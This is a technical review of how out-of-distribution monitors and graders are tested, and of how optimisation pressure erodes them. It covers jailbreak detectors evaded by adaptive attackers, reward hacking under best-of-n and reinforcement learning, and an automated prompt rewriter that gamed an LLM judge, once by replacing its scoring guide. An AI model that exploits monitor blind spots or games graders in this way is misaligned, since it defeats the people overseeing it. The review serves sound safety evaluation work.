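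Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruption is rare. This is reasonable under strong noise, when the model is wrong on four images in five. Under mild noise, a high rejection rate is acceptable only if the fallback can take over for the rest of the approach.

The OOD monitor also failed to react to some harmful changes. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the model's error rate, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same as the 19.1% of uncorrupted images it rejected.

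The OMS monitor did worse than random rejection on images with strong noise. The model was wrong on 82% of these images, but on only 36% of the ones the monitor rejected. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the activations behind each box the model draws, so it has nothing to examine when the model finds no runway.

### Keeping test cases out of the design

A test should include kinds of shift that the builders did not use to fit the monitor, choose its settings or set its threshold. Otherwise the test measures how well the builders handled shifts they already knew about. Hodge and colleagues call for separate data sets for training and verification, and for independent testers to do the verification.

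Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did this for monitors that read a language model's conversations. Commercial safety classifiers have already learned from vast collections of failures, so it is hard to find one that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own:

1. They built a training set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that left out seven kinds of failure. In one of these, the assistant lies about whether a software function worked.
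2. They had a language model search samples of the training data for the excluded failures. It usually reported matches in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were its own mistakes.
3. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would raise an alarm.
4. They tested the monitors on the seven excluded failures.
5. They also tested them on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure false alarms on inputs that are unfamiliar but safe.

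The safety classifier alone caught an average of 39% of the failures. Adding two OOD detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and one on how surprising the text was, raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than using a classifier 20 times larger. The excluded failures may have appeared in the underlying models' pretraining data, so they may not have been entirely new. But Feng and colleagues argue that classifiers learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

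Changing a monitor to catch one kind of attack can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored malicious prompts with examples resembling the suffix attacks. On Llama-3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47% to 10%, and detection of the suffix attacks also got worse. Retesting only the suffix attacks on Llama-3 would have missed these declines.

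The hazardous and normal cases in a test can also differ in some irrelevant way that the detector picks up. One check is to run the test without any hazard. When *OOD-RL-Bench* labelled the last two-thirds of each normal flight as faulty, the detector whose score rises during every flight had an AUROC of 0.81.

### Near and far shifts

The test should include shifts of different sizes and report the results for each size separately. For a camera, large ("far") shifts might include a covered lens or a grey image, and small ("near") shifts might include light haze or an unfamiliar kind of van. Li and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to a classifier's confidence helped considerably on far shifts but made little difference on near ones, which an average over both could hide.

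Testers should also increase the severity of each shift in steps and record the model's error rate and the monitor's rejection rate at each step. Ideally, the rejection rate rises as the model starts to fail. But a monitor can reject too much or too little. The OOD monitor rejected nearly everything under mild noise and did not react to frosted blur.

### Running the whole system

Counting rejected images does not show whether the fallback prevents accidents. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. For a complete system, Guerin and colleagues define their measures by what happens after the monitor's decision:

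$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}[S_m - S_0], \qquad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}[S_* - S_m], \qquad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}[A_0 - A_m]$$

Here $S$ is a score for the safety of everything that follows, and $A$ is a score for how much of its task the system completes. The subscript $m$ means with the monitor, $0$ without it, and $*$ with a model that is always right. The safety gain can now be negative, because a fallback can cause harm.

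Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. In 53 runs, they degraded the camera images with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or an object appeared too suddenly.

When the researchers evaluated the monitor frame by frame, it caught about three-quarters of the errors, with a 6.5% loss of availability. When they evaluated the whole system, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and the loss of availability was 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 220 frames would have an 89% chance of at least one.

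The simulated car stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be on a road. It also never started again, which exaggerates how much the monitor disrupts driving.

A rejection can itself be dangerous. In another of their tests, a monitor checked each site a drone was considering for an emergency landing. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard as measured by unsafe candidate sites, but only about a third as measured by where the drone landed. Rejecting a safe site sometimes left only a worse one.

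Simulation lets testers repeat the same scene with and without the monitor, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulation can differ significantly from the real world. Recorded images are more realistic but never include every threat, so testers need both. After deployment, they also need to record what the system does and label those records later.

### Results for each subgroup

An average can hide a group of cases that the monitor almost always misses. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a simple detector that flags surprising passages of text. On Llama-3, its average AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.96 for MTK. But it was far better on one family, suffix attacks, catching all of them at the 1% threshold while MTK caught none.

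Normal cases should be split into subgroups too. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated harmless prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms, then tested them on prompts from real users. On Mistral, a detector called GradSafe flagged 30% of the real users' harmless prompts. Resetting its threshold on these prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but cut average detection from 75% to 35%, so the curated prompts had made the detector look much better than it would be in use.

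For a landing system, useful subgroups include individual runways, distances and times of day. Distance is especially important because there is no time for a handover close to the runway. The results from Dario and colleagues are averages over all distances, so they do not show how often the monitors miss errors close to the runway.

### How many cases are enough

A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still miss something later. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent hazardous cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

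$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A monitor that misses nothing in 300 cases could still have a miss rate as high as about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. *OOD-RL-Bench* used 20 flights for each fault, so a detector that caught the fault in all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

The formula requires independent cases. The 2,212 runway images come from only 79 runways, and images of the same runway tend to give the same result. If they always did, the test would contain 79 independent cases, and a perfect result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 3.7%.

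Tests often include too few accidents, or too few examples from a subgroup, to measure a monitor's reliability precisely. The driving simulation had about eight accidents without the monitor, and the monitor prevented about four of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it prevents runs from 16% to 84%. One jailbreak family had 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 91% for its detection rate.

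A detector's test results can depend on how its builders fitted it, and adding test cases does not measure this dependence. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's stored prompts at random and kept the test prompts the same, detection of the suffix attacks on Mistral varied from 0% to 100%. They also compared MTK's published random settings with about 50 alternatives. By average AUROC, the published setting ranked first for three models and second for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those settings, but a new random draw will probably give somewhat worse results. Reporting the range of results over several draws would show how much they vary with the draw.

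### When something optimises against the monitor

All these limits apply only if future hazardous cases resemble the test cases and occur independently of whether the monitor would flag them. These conditions fail under optimisation pressure, because a search or training process can select for cases that the monitor misses.

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of hazardous outputs, and a process generates many versions of one, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is

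$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

after 100 versions and about 95% after 300. If the process keeps only versions that raise no alarm, every hazardous output it keeps is a miss. The monitor has not changed, and its 1% miss rate is still correct for random cases.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published jailbreaks, which attackers had not adapted to the detector. They cite earlier research showing that attackers who know about a detector can alter a model's internal activations to evade it. The detector would therefore probably catch such attackers less often than it caught the published jailbreaks.

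A larger test of the same kind would estimate the average miss rate more precisely, but it would not solve this problem, because an optimising process only has to find some of the misses, however rare they are among random cases. Testers can run such a process against the monitor and record how often it finds a miss. If it finds none, that is evidence only about that process at that level of effort, and a stronger process may still find one.

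## How optimisation weakens a monitor that affects decisions

Developers can use a monitor's results to pick a model version, discard outputs, reward a model during training or choose training data for the next model. Each of these uses favours whatever passed the monitor, including the bad cases it missed. If those cases also do well on whatever else the process rewards, such as profit or user ratings, selection makes them more common.

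### A worked example

Suppose a company has a model draft business plans. A monitor rejects the suspicious ones, and the company adopts the passing plan with the highest expected profit. One plan in ten is bad, say because it involves fraud, and the monitor catches 95% of the bad ones. That leaves 0.5% of all drafts both bad and undetected. Suppose also that fraud pays so well that any undetected bad plan beats every good one. With $n$ independent drafts, the company adopts a bad plan whenever at least one undetected bad plan is among them:

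$$P(\text{bad plan adopted}) = 1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

| Drafts | Chance that the adopted plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

On fresh drafts, the monitor still catches 95% of the bad plans.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) derives this formula for a case like the one above. A better monitor delays the problem but does not remove it. The chance of adopting a bad plan reaches 50% at 139 drafts when the monitor catches 95% of bad plans, and at about 1,390 drafts when it catches 99.5%.

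### What the example assumes

The formula assumes that every task carries the same risk. If all the undetected bad plans came from 1% of tasks, even 1,000 drafts per task would lead to a bad plan in only about 1% of tasks. Real tasks vary a great deal. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a language model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved about a third of the problems.

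The assumption about profit matters even more. If bad plans earn no more than good ones on average and their profits vary by the same amount, the chance of adopting a bad plan stays at about 0.55% regardless of the number of drafts, because that is the share of passing plans that are bad. In an intermediate case, profits follow bell curves of equal width, and the average bad plan earns one standard deviation more than the average good one. The chance is then roughly 4% with 100 drafts and 8% with 1,000, and it reaches 50% only after tens of millions.

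Wachi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If undetected bad outputs are sufficiently more common than good ones among the very highest scores, the chance of selecting a bad one approaches 100% as the number of draws grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake. In their experiments with language models, the chance that an undetected unsafe output would outrank every safe one rose with the number of draws.

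False alarms make no difference to the formula, because an undetected bad plan wins whether or not the monitor has rejected some good ones.

### Choosing the version with the fewest alarms

A model version can cause few alarms because it makes few errors or because the monitor misses its errors. Suppose the current version is wrong on 10% of cases and the monitor catches 95% of these errors. If we ignore false alarms, 9.5% of cases cause alarms. One possible replacement is wrong on 6% of cases, with the same detection rate, so it causes alarms on 5.7%. Another is still wrong on 10%, but the monitor catches only half of its errors, so it causes alarms on 5%. Developers who pick the version with the fewest alarms will choose the second replacement. Undetected errors then rise from 0.5% of cases to 5%, whereas the first replacement would have reduced them to 0.3%.

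Detection rates can differ widely between models. Iyengar measured what share of 17 models' wrong solutions to programming problems passed a standard set of tests. The share ranged from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Reward models, which score outputs instead of passing or failing them, also accepted more of a stronger model's wrong answers at a fixed threshold, but this difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model.

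Comparing many versions also favours those that were lucky in testing. If 20 versions all have a true alarm rate of 5% and developers test each on 1,000 cases, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.7%. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, liken this kind of effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

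If the winning version's low alarm rate was luck, the rate returns to 5% on fresh cases. If its errors are harder to detect, the rate stays low, but people who check a random sample of its outputs find as many errors as before.

### Resampling until an output passes

Some systems respond to an alarm by generating another output, and use the first one that passes. In the business example, this would give a bad plan about 0.55% of the time, because the system doesn't select for more profitable plans. The risk is much greater on tasks where the model almost always fails.

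Suppose 99% of the outputs for one difficult request are bad. If the system makes a single attempt, the monitor stops 94% of outputs, 5% are bad and undetected, and 1% are good. If the system resamples until an output passes, most of the requests that the monitor would have stopped end in an undetected bad output, because these are about five times as common as good ones. As a result, 83% of the outputs the system uses are bad.

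Iyengar gives the chance of a correct result after up to $N$ attempts as

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1 - (1 - s)^N\big)$$

where $s$ is the chance that an output passes and $a$ the chance that it passes and is correct. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but the chance of a correct result never exceeds $a/s$, the share of passing outputs that are correct. In the difficult request, this limit is 17%.

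*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the best number of attempts at programming problems was often below ten when wrong solutions were penalised. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. This effect is therefore visible in the record of attempts, where outputs that passed on the tenth try contain more errors than those that passed on the first.

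### Reinforcement learning in which alarms cost reward

Resampling can only select from outputs the model already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it can make a rare kind of output common.

Suppose that a good output earns 1 point, a bad one earns 2, and an alarm costs 3. A detected bad output then earns −1. Suppose also that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result, which Khalaf and colleagues describe, multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Starting from the mix in the business example, and assuming that the monitor always misses the same kind of bad output, the results are:

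| Optimisation strength $\lambda$ | Outputs that cause an alarm | Undetected bad outputs | Share of bad outputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 45% | under 0.001% |

Mild optimisation reduces the total share of bad outputs, counting both kinds, from 10% to 2.9%. With $\lambda = 3$, the share is back at 10%, and almost none of these outputs cause an alarm. Developers who look only at the alarm rate would see steady improvement. To see the damage, they would have to label a sample of the new model's outputs and measure how many of the bad ones the monitor catches, because it still catches 95% of the old model's bad outputs.

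### Retraining on filtered data

Developers may also remove flagged examples before training the next model. In the business example, this leaves a data set in which 0.55% of the plans are bad. A model that reproduces this mix is much better than the original, which produced 10% bad plans. But if the monitor consistently misses one kind of bad plan, only that kind remains in the data. The monitor will then catch almost none of the new model's bad plans, and filtering the data again will remove no more bad plans.

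The monitor would still catch 95% of the new model's bad plans if its misses were random, but misses are often far from random, at least among learned graders. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts, as graders, on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a model accepted about half of them. If each had done so at random, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight models, but the actual share was a third.

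Stroebl and colleagues expect incorrect examples that pass the filter to limit how much models can gain from training on filtered data. The monitor can also get worse if developers refit it on the same data, because the errors it missed then count as normal. When this happens, each round of filtering removes fewer examples, but people who check the remaining ones by hand keep finding the same kinds of error.

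### Operators loosening the threshold

Operators see every false alarm, but they learn of a miss only if something goes wrong and somebody investigates. If they raise the threshold a little after each false alarm, nothing prompts them to lower it until there is an accident. Here, the pressure to reduce false alarms changes the monitor's settings instead of the model's outputs.

A few small increases in the threshold can greatly reduce the share of hazardous cases a monitor catches. If the scores of hazardous cases follow a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 4 catches 98% of them, a threshold of 5 catches 84%, and a threshold of 6 catches half.

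This is probably the easiest kind of weakening to detect. The settings log records each change, and the monitor does worse even on the test set engineers used before deployment.

### Outsiders who gain by passing

Spammers, fraudsters and people who write jailbreaks all benefit when a monitor lets their inputs through. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try a different method and the monitor stops 95% of them. If everybody then copies the 50 methods that worked, the monitor may stop almost none of the next day's attacks, even though it hasn't changed.

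A single attacker can also run the whole search. Wachi and colleagues cite research in which repeated random variations of a prompt substantially raised the success rate of jailbreaks. Such a search leaves a series of nearly identical inputs ending with one that passes, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts. Copying is harder to detect from the monitor's records because the number of alarms falls. The evidence is instead in complaints and losses, which do not fall with the alarms.

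### The best-of-n divergence bound

Researchers often measure optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a model's outputs before and after it. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$ and $\pi(y)$ its probability after optimisation, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a simple limit:

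$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) \leq \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The limit is 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The formula is close to exact when each possible output is so rare that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the draws.

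The divergence limits how much harm selection can add. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an inequality which implies that the share of undetected bad outputs can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For 16 draws, this allows a rise of up to 96 percentage points, while the actual rise in the business example is 7 points. Counting draws gives a tighter limit. Selecting from $n$ draws can multiply the probability of any kind of output by at most $n$, so undetected bad plans can make up at most 8% of selected plans after 16 draws.

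Distance alone can't predict the harm because it doesn't show whether the outputs got better or worse. In the business example, a process that produced only undetected bad plans, in their original proportions, would be $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, from the starting point. A process could also move 5.3 nats by favouring an equally rare set of excellent plans.

Wahi shows that a shorter move can be more harmful than a longer one. Suppose a model has three equally likely outputs, and the grader overrates the second. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% is a move of 0.280 nats, but it makes the overrated output less common. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% is a move of only 0.013 nats, yet it makes that output more common.

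### Reward models and overoptimisation

Much of the experimental evidence comes from learned graders, which score how good an output is, rather than from OOD detectors. The effects may differ in size for a monitor, but the same mechanism can apply because OOD detectors also make consistent errors that selection could favour. For example, some autoencoders reconstructed plain grey images better than the photographs they were trained on.

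The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and had it label 100,000 comparisons between outputs. They trained other reward models on these labels, most of them much smaller, and then optimised language models against them. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the stand-in's score closely followed

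$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same gain or the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

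*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a much larger stand-in and newer reward models. It concludes that achievable performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation does not improve performance unless there is more training data. To double the useful divergence, developers would need to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

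### Prompts that satisfy the judge

Optimisation can exploit a grader without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's prompts. A third model acted as judge, and the system kept the prompts that scored best.

In one case, the task was to find defects in documents and explain them. The rewritten prompt told the model to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of terms the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

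In another case, the system was improving the judge's prompt, and the rewriting model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average difference from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to them than the judge's real scores. The system therefore selected the broken prompt, and only a human check revealed the problem. The weakness was in the software around the judge, which developers might not think of as part of the grader.

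These observations come from a company's own systems, not a controlled experiment. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the observations show that a score can rise sharply without the work improving.

### Training against deliberately weakened graders

A controlled test needs a task where the true quality of every output is known. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on access-control rules, which allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. A language model had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. A program could work out the true causes and so score every explanation exactly.

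The researchers then trained the model against this exact grader and against weakened versions of it. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table shows how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and the true score after 150 training steps. Where the table lists two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Grader | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
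|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Checks only that the true causes are included | 13% | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |

The grader that checked only whether the model named enough features did not penalise naming too many. In one run, the model went from naming about six features to between seven and eight, even in cases where three would have been enough. The score from this grader reached 0.940 in that run, while the true score fell to 0.667. The grader that checked only the decision soon gave nearly every output full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

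At the same rate of ranking mistakes, graders that overrated bad explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated good ones, though the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 7.3. A monitor's equivalent of overrating is a miss, which selection can exploit, while a false alarm usually just wastes a good output.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In all ten repetitions, which used different software, models and settings, the grader that checked for "enough" features lowered the true score compared with exact grading, and the drop was statistically clear in seven. But the grader lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

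### When the pressure is weak or harmless

If an alarm only triggers a fallback, and nobody uses the verdicts to change the system, no selection occurs. In the business example, undetected bad plans would stay at 0.5%. Selecting among a few candidates also adds little risk, since five drafts raise the chance of an undetected bad plan to at most 2.5%.

A grader's errors are also harmless to selection if they leave the ranking unchanged. For example, adding the same amount to every score does not affect which output comes first. In the access-control experiments, a grader with one rule missing gave scores that were much too low, but the model still reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840 because the grader usually ranked the explanations correctly. Using a language model as the grader also did no measurable harm in the single run that tested it. For a monitor that compares scores with a threshold,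 adding a constant to every score is harmless only if engineers move the threshold by the same amount.

Khalaf and colleagues show that, for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so optimising against an imperfect grader does not always make quality rise and then fall.

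Optimisation seems to have worked on Wahi's largest test set, which has 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used to improve the prompt and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, so the gain was not limited to the cases used for optimisation. But the same kind of judge scored both groups, and a prompt fitted to that judge's preferences would also have improved on both.

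## Using a detector's score as a training signal

Developers sometimes build a detector's score into planning or training. A model's predictions tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar cases, so a penalty on the anomaly score can keep an optimiser from relying on those predictions. Such penalties have improved simulated robots and language models. But the optimiser can also exploit the detector's errors, so a low score becomes weaker evidence that the result is safe.

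### How planners exploit a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses its past experience to learn a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted return, which is the total reward up to some horizon $H$:

$$G = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} r(s_\tau, a_\tau)$$

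It usually carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

This search favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 900 familiar plans, each with a true return of 10, and 100 unfamiliar plans, each with a true return of 5. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 5 for unfamiliar ones. The highest predicted return is then about 13.2 among the familiar plans and about 17.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner nearly always picks an unfamiliar plan and gets a return of 5 instead of 10.

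Boney and colleagues describe planning as, in effect, an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model. They demonstrated the problem on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, where the task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. They trained a model on about 500,000 steps of ordinary operation and used it to plan 30 hours ahead. Even with that much data, the plan optimised against the model moved the valves abruptly, and the reactor soon departed from the model's predictions and exceeded its pressure limit.

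### Subtracting the denoising error

Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder $g$, trained on the same past experience as the model. The planner subtracts its denoising error from the predicted return:

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G - \alpha \sum_\tau \|g(x_\tau) - x_\tau\|^2$$

Here $x_\tau$ is a short window of consecutive states and actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, suppose the penalty takes 0.5 off the familiar plans and 9 off the unfamiliar ones. The best familiar plan then scores about 12.7 and the best unfamiliar plan 8.5, so the planner picks a familiar plan and earns 10.

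With the penalty, the reactor's behaviour stayed close to the prediction, and the reactor reached its production target in about ten hours, much sooner than with hand-designed controllers.

Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run as fast as it can by turning six joints. They compared two ways of searching for a plan. The cross-entropy method draws many random plans, keeps the best and draws new ones near them. Adam, an algorithm best known for training neural networks, follows the gradient of the predicted return. The table gives the average return the robot actually achieved in the simulator.

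| Search method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Adam | Failed | 12,796 |

Without the penalty, Adam's plans drove the simulator into unstable states. Adam is a more efficient optimiser than the cross-entropy method, which probably made it better at finding the model's mistakes. The cross-entropy method is cruder, which seems to be part of why it was less affected. Its 18% improvement with the penalty is less certain than Adam's improvement, because the test used only three trained models and the reported spread was around 3,000 in both conditions.

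The penalty made no noticeable difference on Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole with a single control. The learned model was accurate after a few attempts, and the planner stayed within the training data even without the penalty. A penalty of this kind is useful only when the model has errors and the planner has enough freedom to exploit them.

The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues used it from the start of learning, the simulated robot found an effective way to run within a couple of attempts but stopped improving after about ten. An earlier method without the penalty learned more slowly but eventually did better. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar collects little data about it, so its model of unfamiliar situations stays poor and it continues to need the penalty.

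### Whether a planner can exploit the denoiser

Boney and colleagues recognised that the network meant to stop the planner from exploiting the model's errors has errors of its own, which the planner could exploit instead. They argue that this will not happen with a denoising autoencoder, because it learns the gradient of the log density directly, whereas most other methods learn the density itself.

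The argument has some force if the planner uses the denoiser's correction as a direction. It is weaker for the penalty in their experiments, which uses only the correction's size. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle by steering either to −2 or to 2, and the denoiser trained on their behaviour with noise of variance 1. The best possible denoiser is then

$$g(x) = 2\tanh(2x)$$

For a steering value of 0.1, it returns 0.39. The correction is 0.29 to the right, away from the obstacle, and a planner that moved in that direction would end up near 2. But the penalty is the square of the correction, about 0.09, and it falls to zero at a steering value of 0. A planner that reduces the penalty can therefore move from 0.1 to 0 and hit the obstacle.

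Boney and colleagues derived the version that follows the direction but used the simpler penalty because the other gave no benefit in their tests. The cross-entropy method could not have followed a direction anyway, since it only compares the values of finished plans. Their theoretical answer therefore does not fully cover their own experiments. Even a denoiser that learns the gradient can learn it wrongly where there is little data.

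The experiments are still good evidence that the penalty helped, because the returns in the table come from the simulator, not from the model or the denoiser. A plan that merely exploited errors in both networks would have scored badly in the simulator, even if its denoising error was low.

### Separating harmful from useful unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying actions itself. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and learns to prefer actions with high values. If it overestimates the value of an action that is absent from the record, no later experience corrects the mistake. The usual remedy is to penalise all unfamiliar actions, but this also makes it harder for the agent to improve on mediocre recorded behaviour.

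DOSER, the method for which Wang and colleagues built their diffusion-based detector, tries to penalise only the harmful unfamiliar actions. It treats an action as unfamiliar if its denoising error exceeds a threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. It then classifies the action in three steps:

1. A learned model predicts the state that the action would lead to.
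2. A second diffusion model scores that state. If the state is unfamiliar too, the action counts as harmful.
3. If the state is familiar, DOSER compares its estimated value with that of the state predicted after the best of ten familiar actions. The unfamiliar action counts as useful if its state is worth at least as much, and as harmful otherwise.

Training pulls the value of a harmful action towards the lowest possible return, which is −366 in Half-Cheetah. It pulls the value of a useful action towards

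$$0.9\,\big(Q(s, a^*) + \delta_V\big)$$

where $a^*$ is the best familiar action and $\delta_V$ is the difference between the values of the two predicted states. If the familiar action is worth 100 and the unfamiliar one leads to a state worth 20 more, the target is 108, so the agent learns to prefer the unfamiliar action. If the state is worth only 5 more, the target is 94.5 and the familiar action still ranks first. The factor of 0.9 thus demands a clear predicted advantage before the agent departs from the record.

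Wang and colleagues tested DOSER on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks on which a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. Over nine tasks with simulated walking and running robots, DOSER averaged 93.2, practically level with the best earlier method, A2PR, which averaged 93.0. DOSER had the highest score on only three of these tasks. Its clearest advantage was on the Half-Cheetah task with training data from mixed, mostly mediocre behaviour, where it scored 63.0, compared with 56.6 for the best earlier method. On two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, it averaged 83.6, compared with 72.7 for the best earlier method with published results.

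An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggests that the plain penalty is already effective. Averaged over the nine tasks:

| Version of DOSER | Average score |
|---|---|
| Penalises every unfamiliar action | 91.6 |
| Penalises only harmful unfamiliar actions | 92.1 |
| Also raises the value of useful ones | 93.2 |

Telling harmful unfamiliar actions from useful ones therefore added 1.6 points. The middle version did slightly worse than the simplest one on three of the nine tasks. The distinction also depends on the model that predicts the next state. When Wang and colleagues replaced that model with a checkpoint from early in its training, performance fell, and on one task it could drop below that of the version that penalises every unfamiliar action.

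### How good the DOSER detector is after training

Wang and colleagues tested the detector by adding random noise to 5,000 recorded actions. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of the unaltered actions, it caught 58% of the actions with the mildest noise, 97% at twice that noise level and 100% at ten times. The AUROC for the mildest noise was 0.96, which again shows that a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still miss many anomalies at a practical threshold.

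Random noise is an easier test than the one the detector faces during training. Training steers the agent toward actions with high estimated values, and an overrated action escapes the penalty if the detector mistakes it for a familiar one. The detector missed 42% of mildly altered actions, which the agent could therefore choose without penalty. How much this matters depends on whether the missed actions include overrated ones, which a test with random noise cannot show.

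The same doubt applies to a proof in the paper. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one. The limit shrinks with the detector's error rate, but the proof assumes that this rate holds for every state and action. If a detector is wrong on 1% of actions overall because it is always wrong about one particular kind, the proof would have to use an error rate of 100%.

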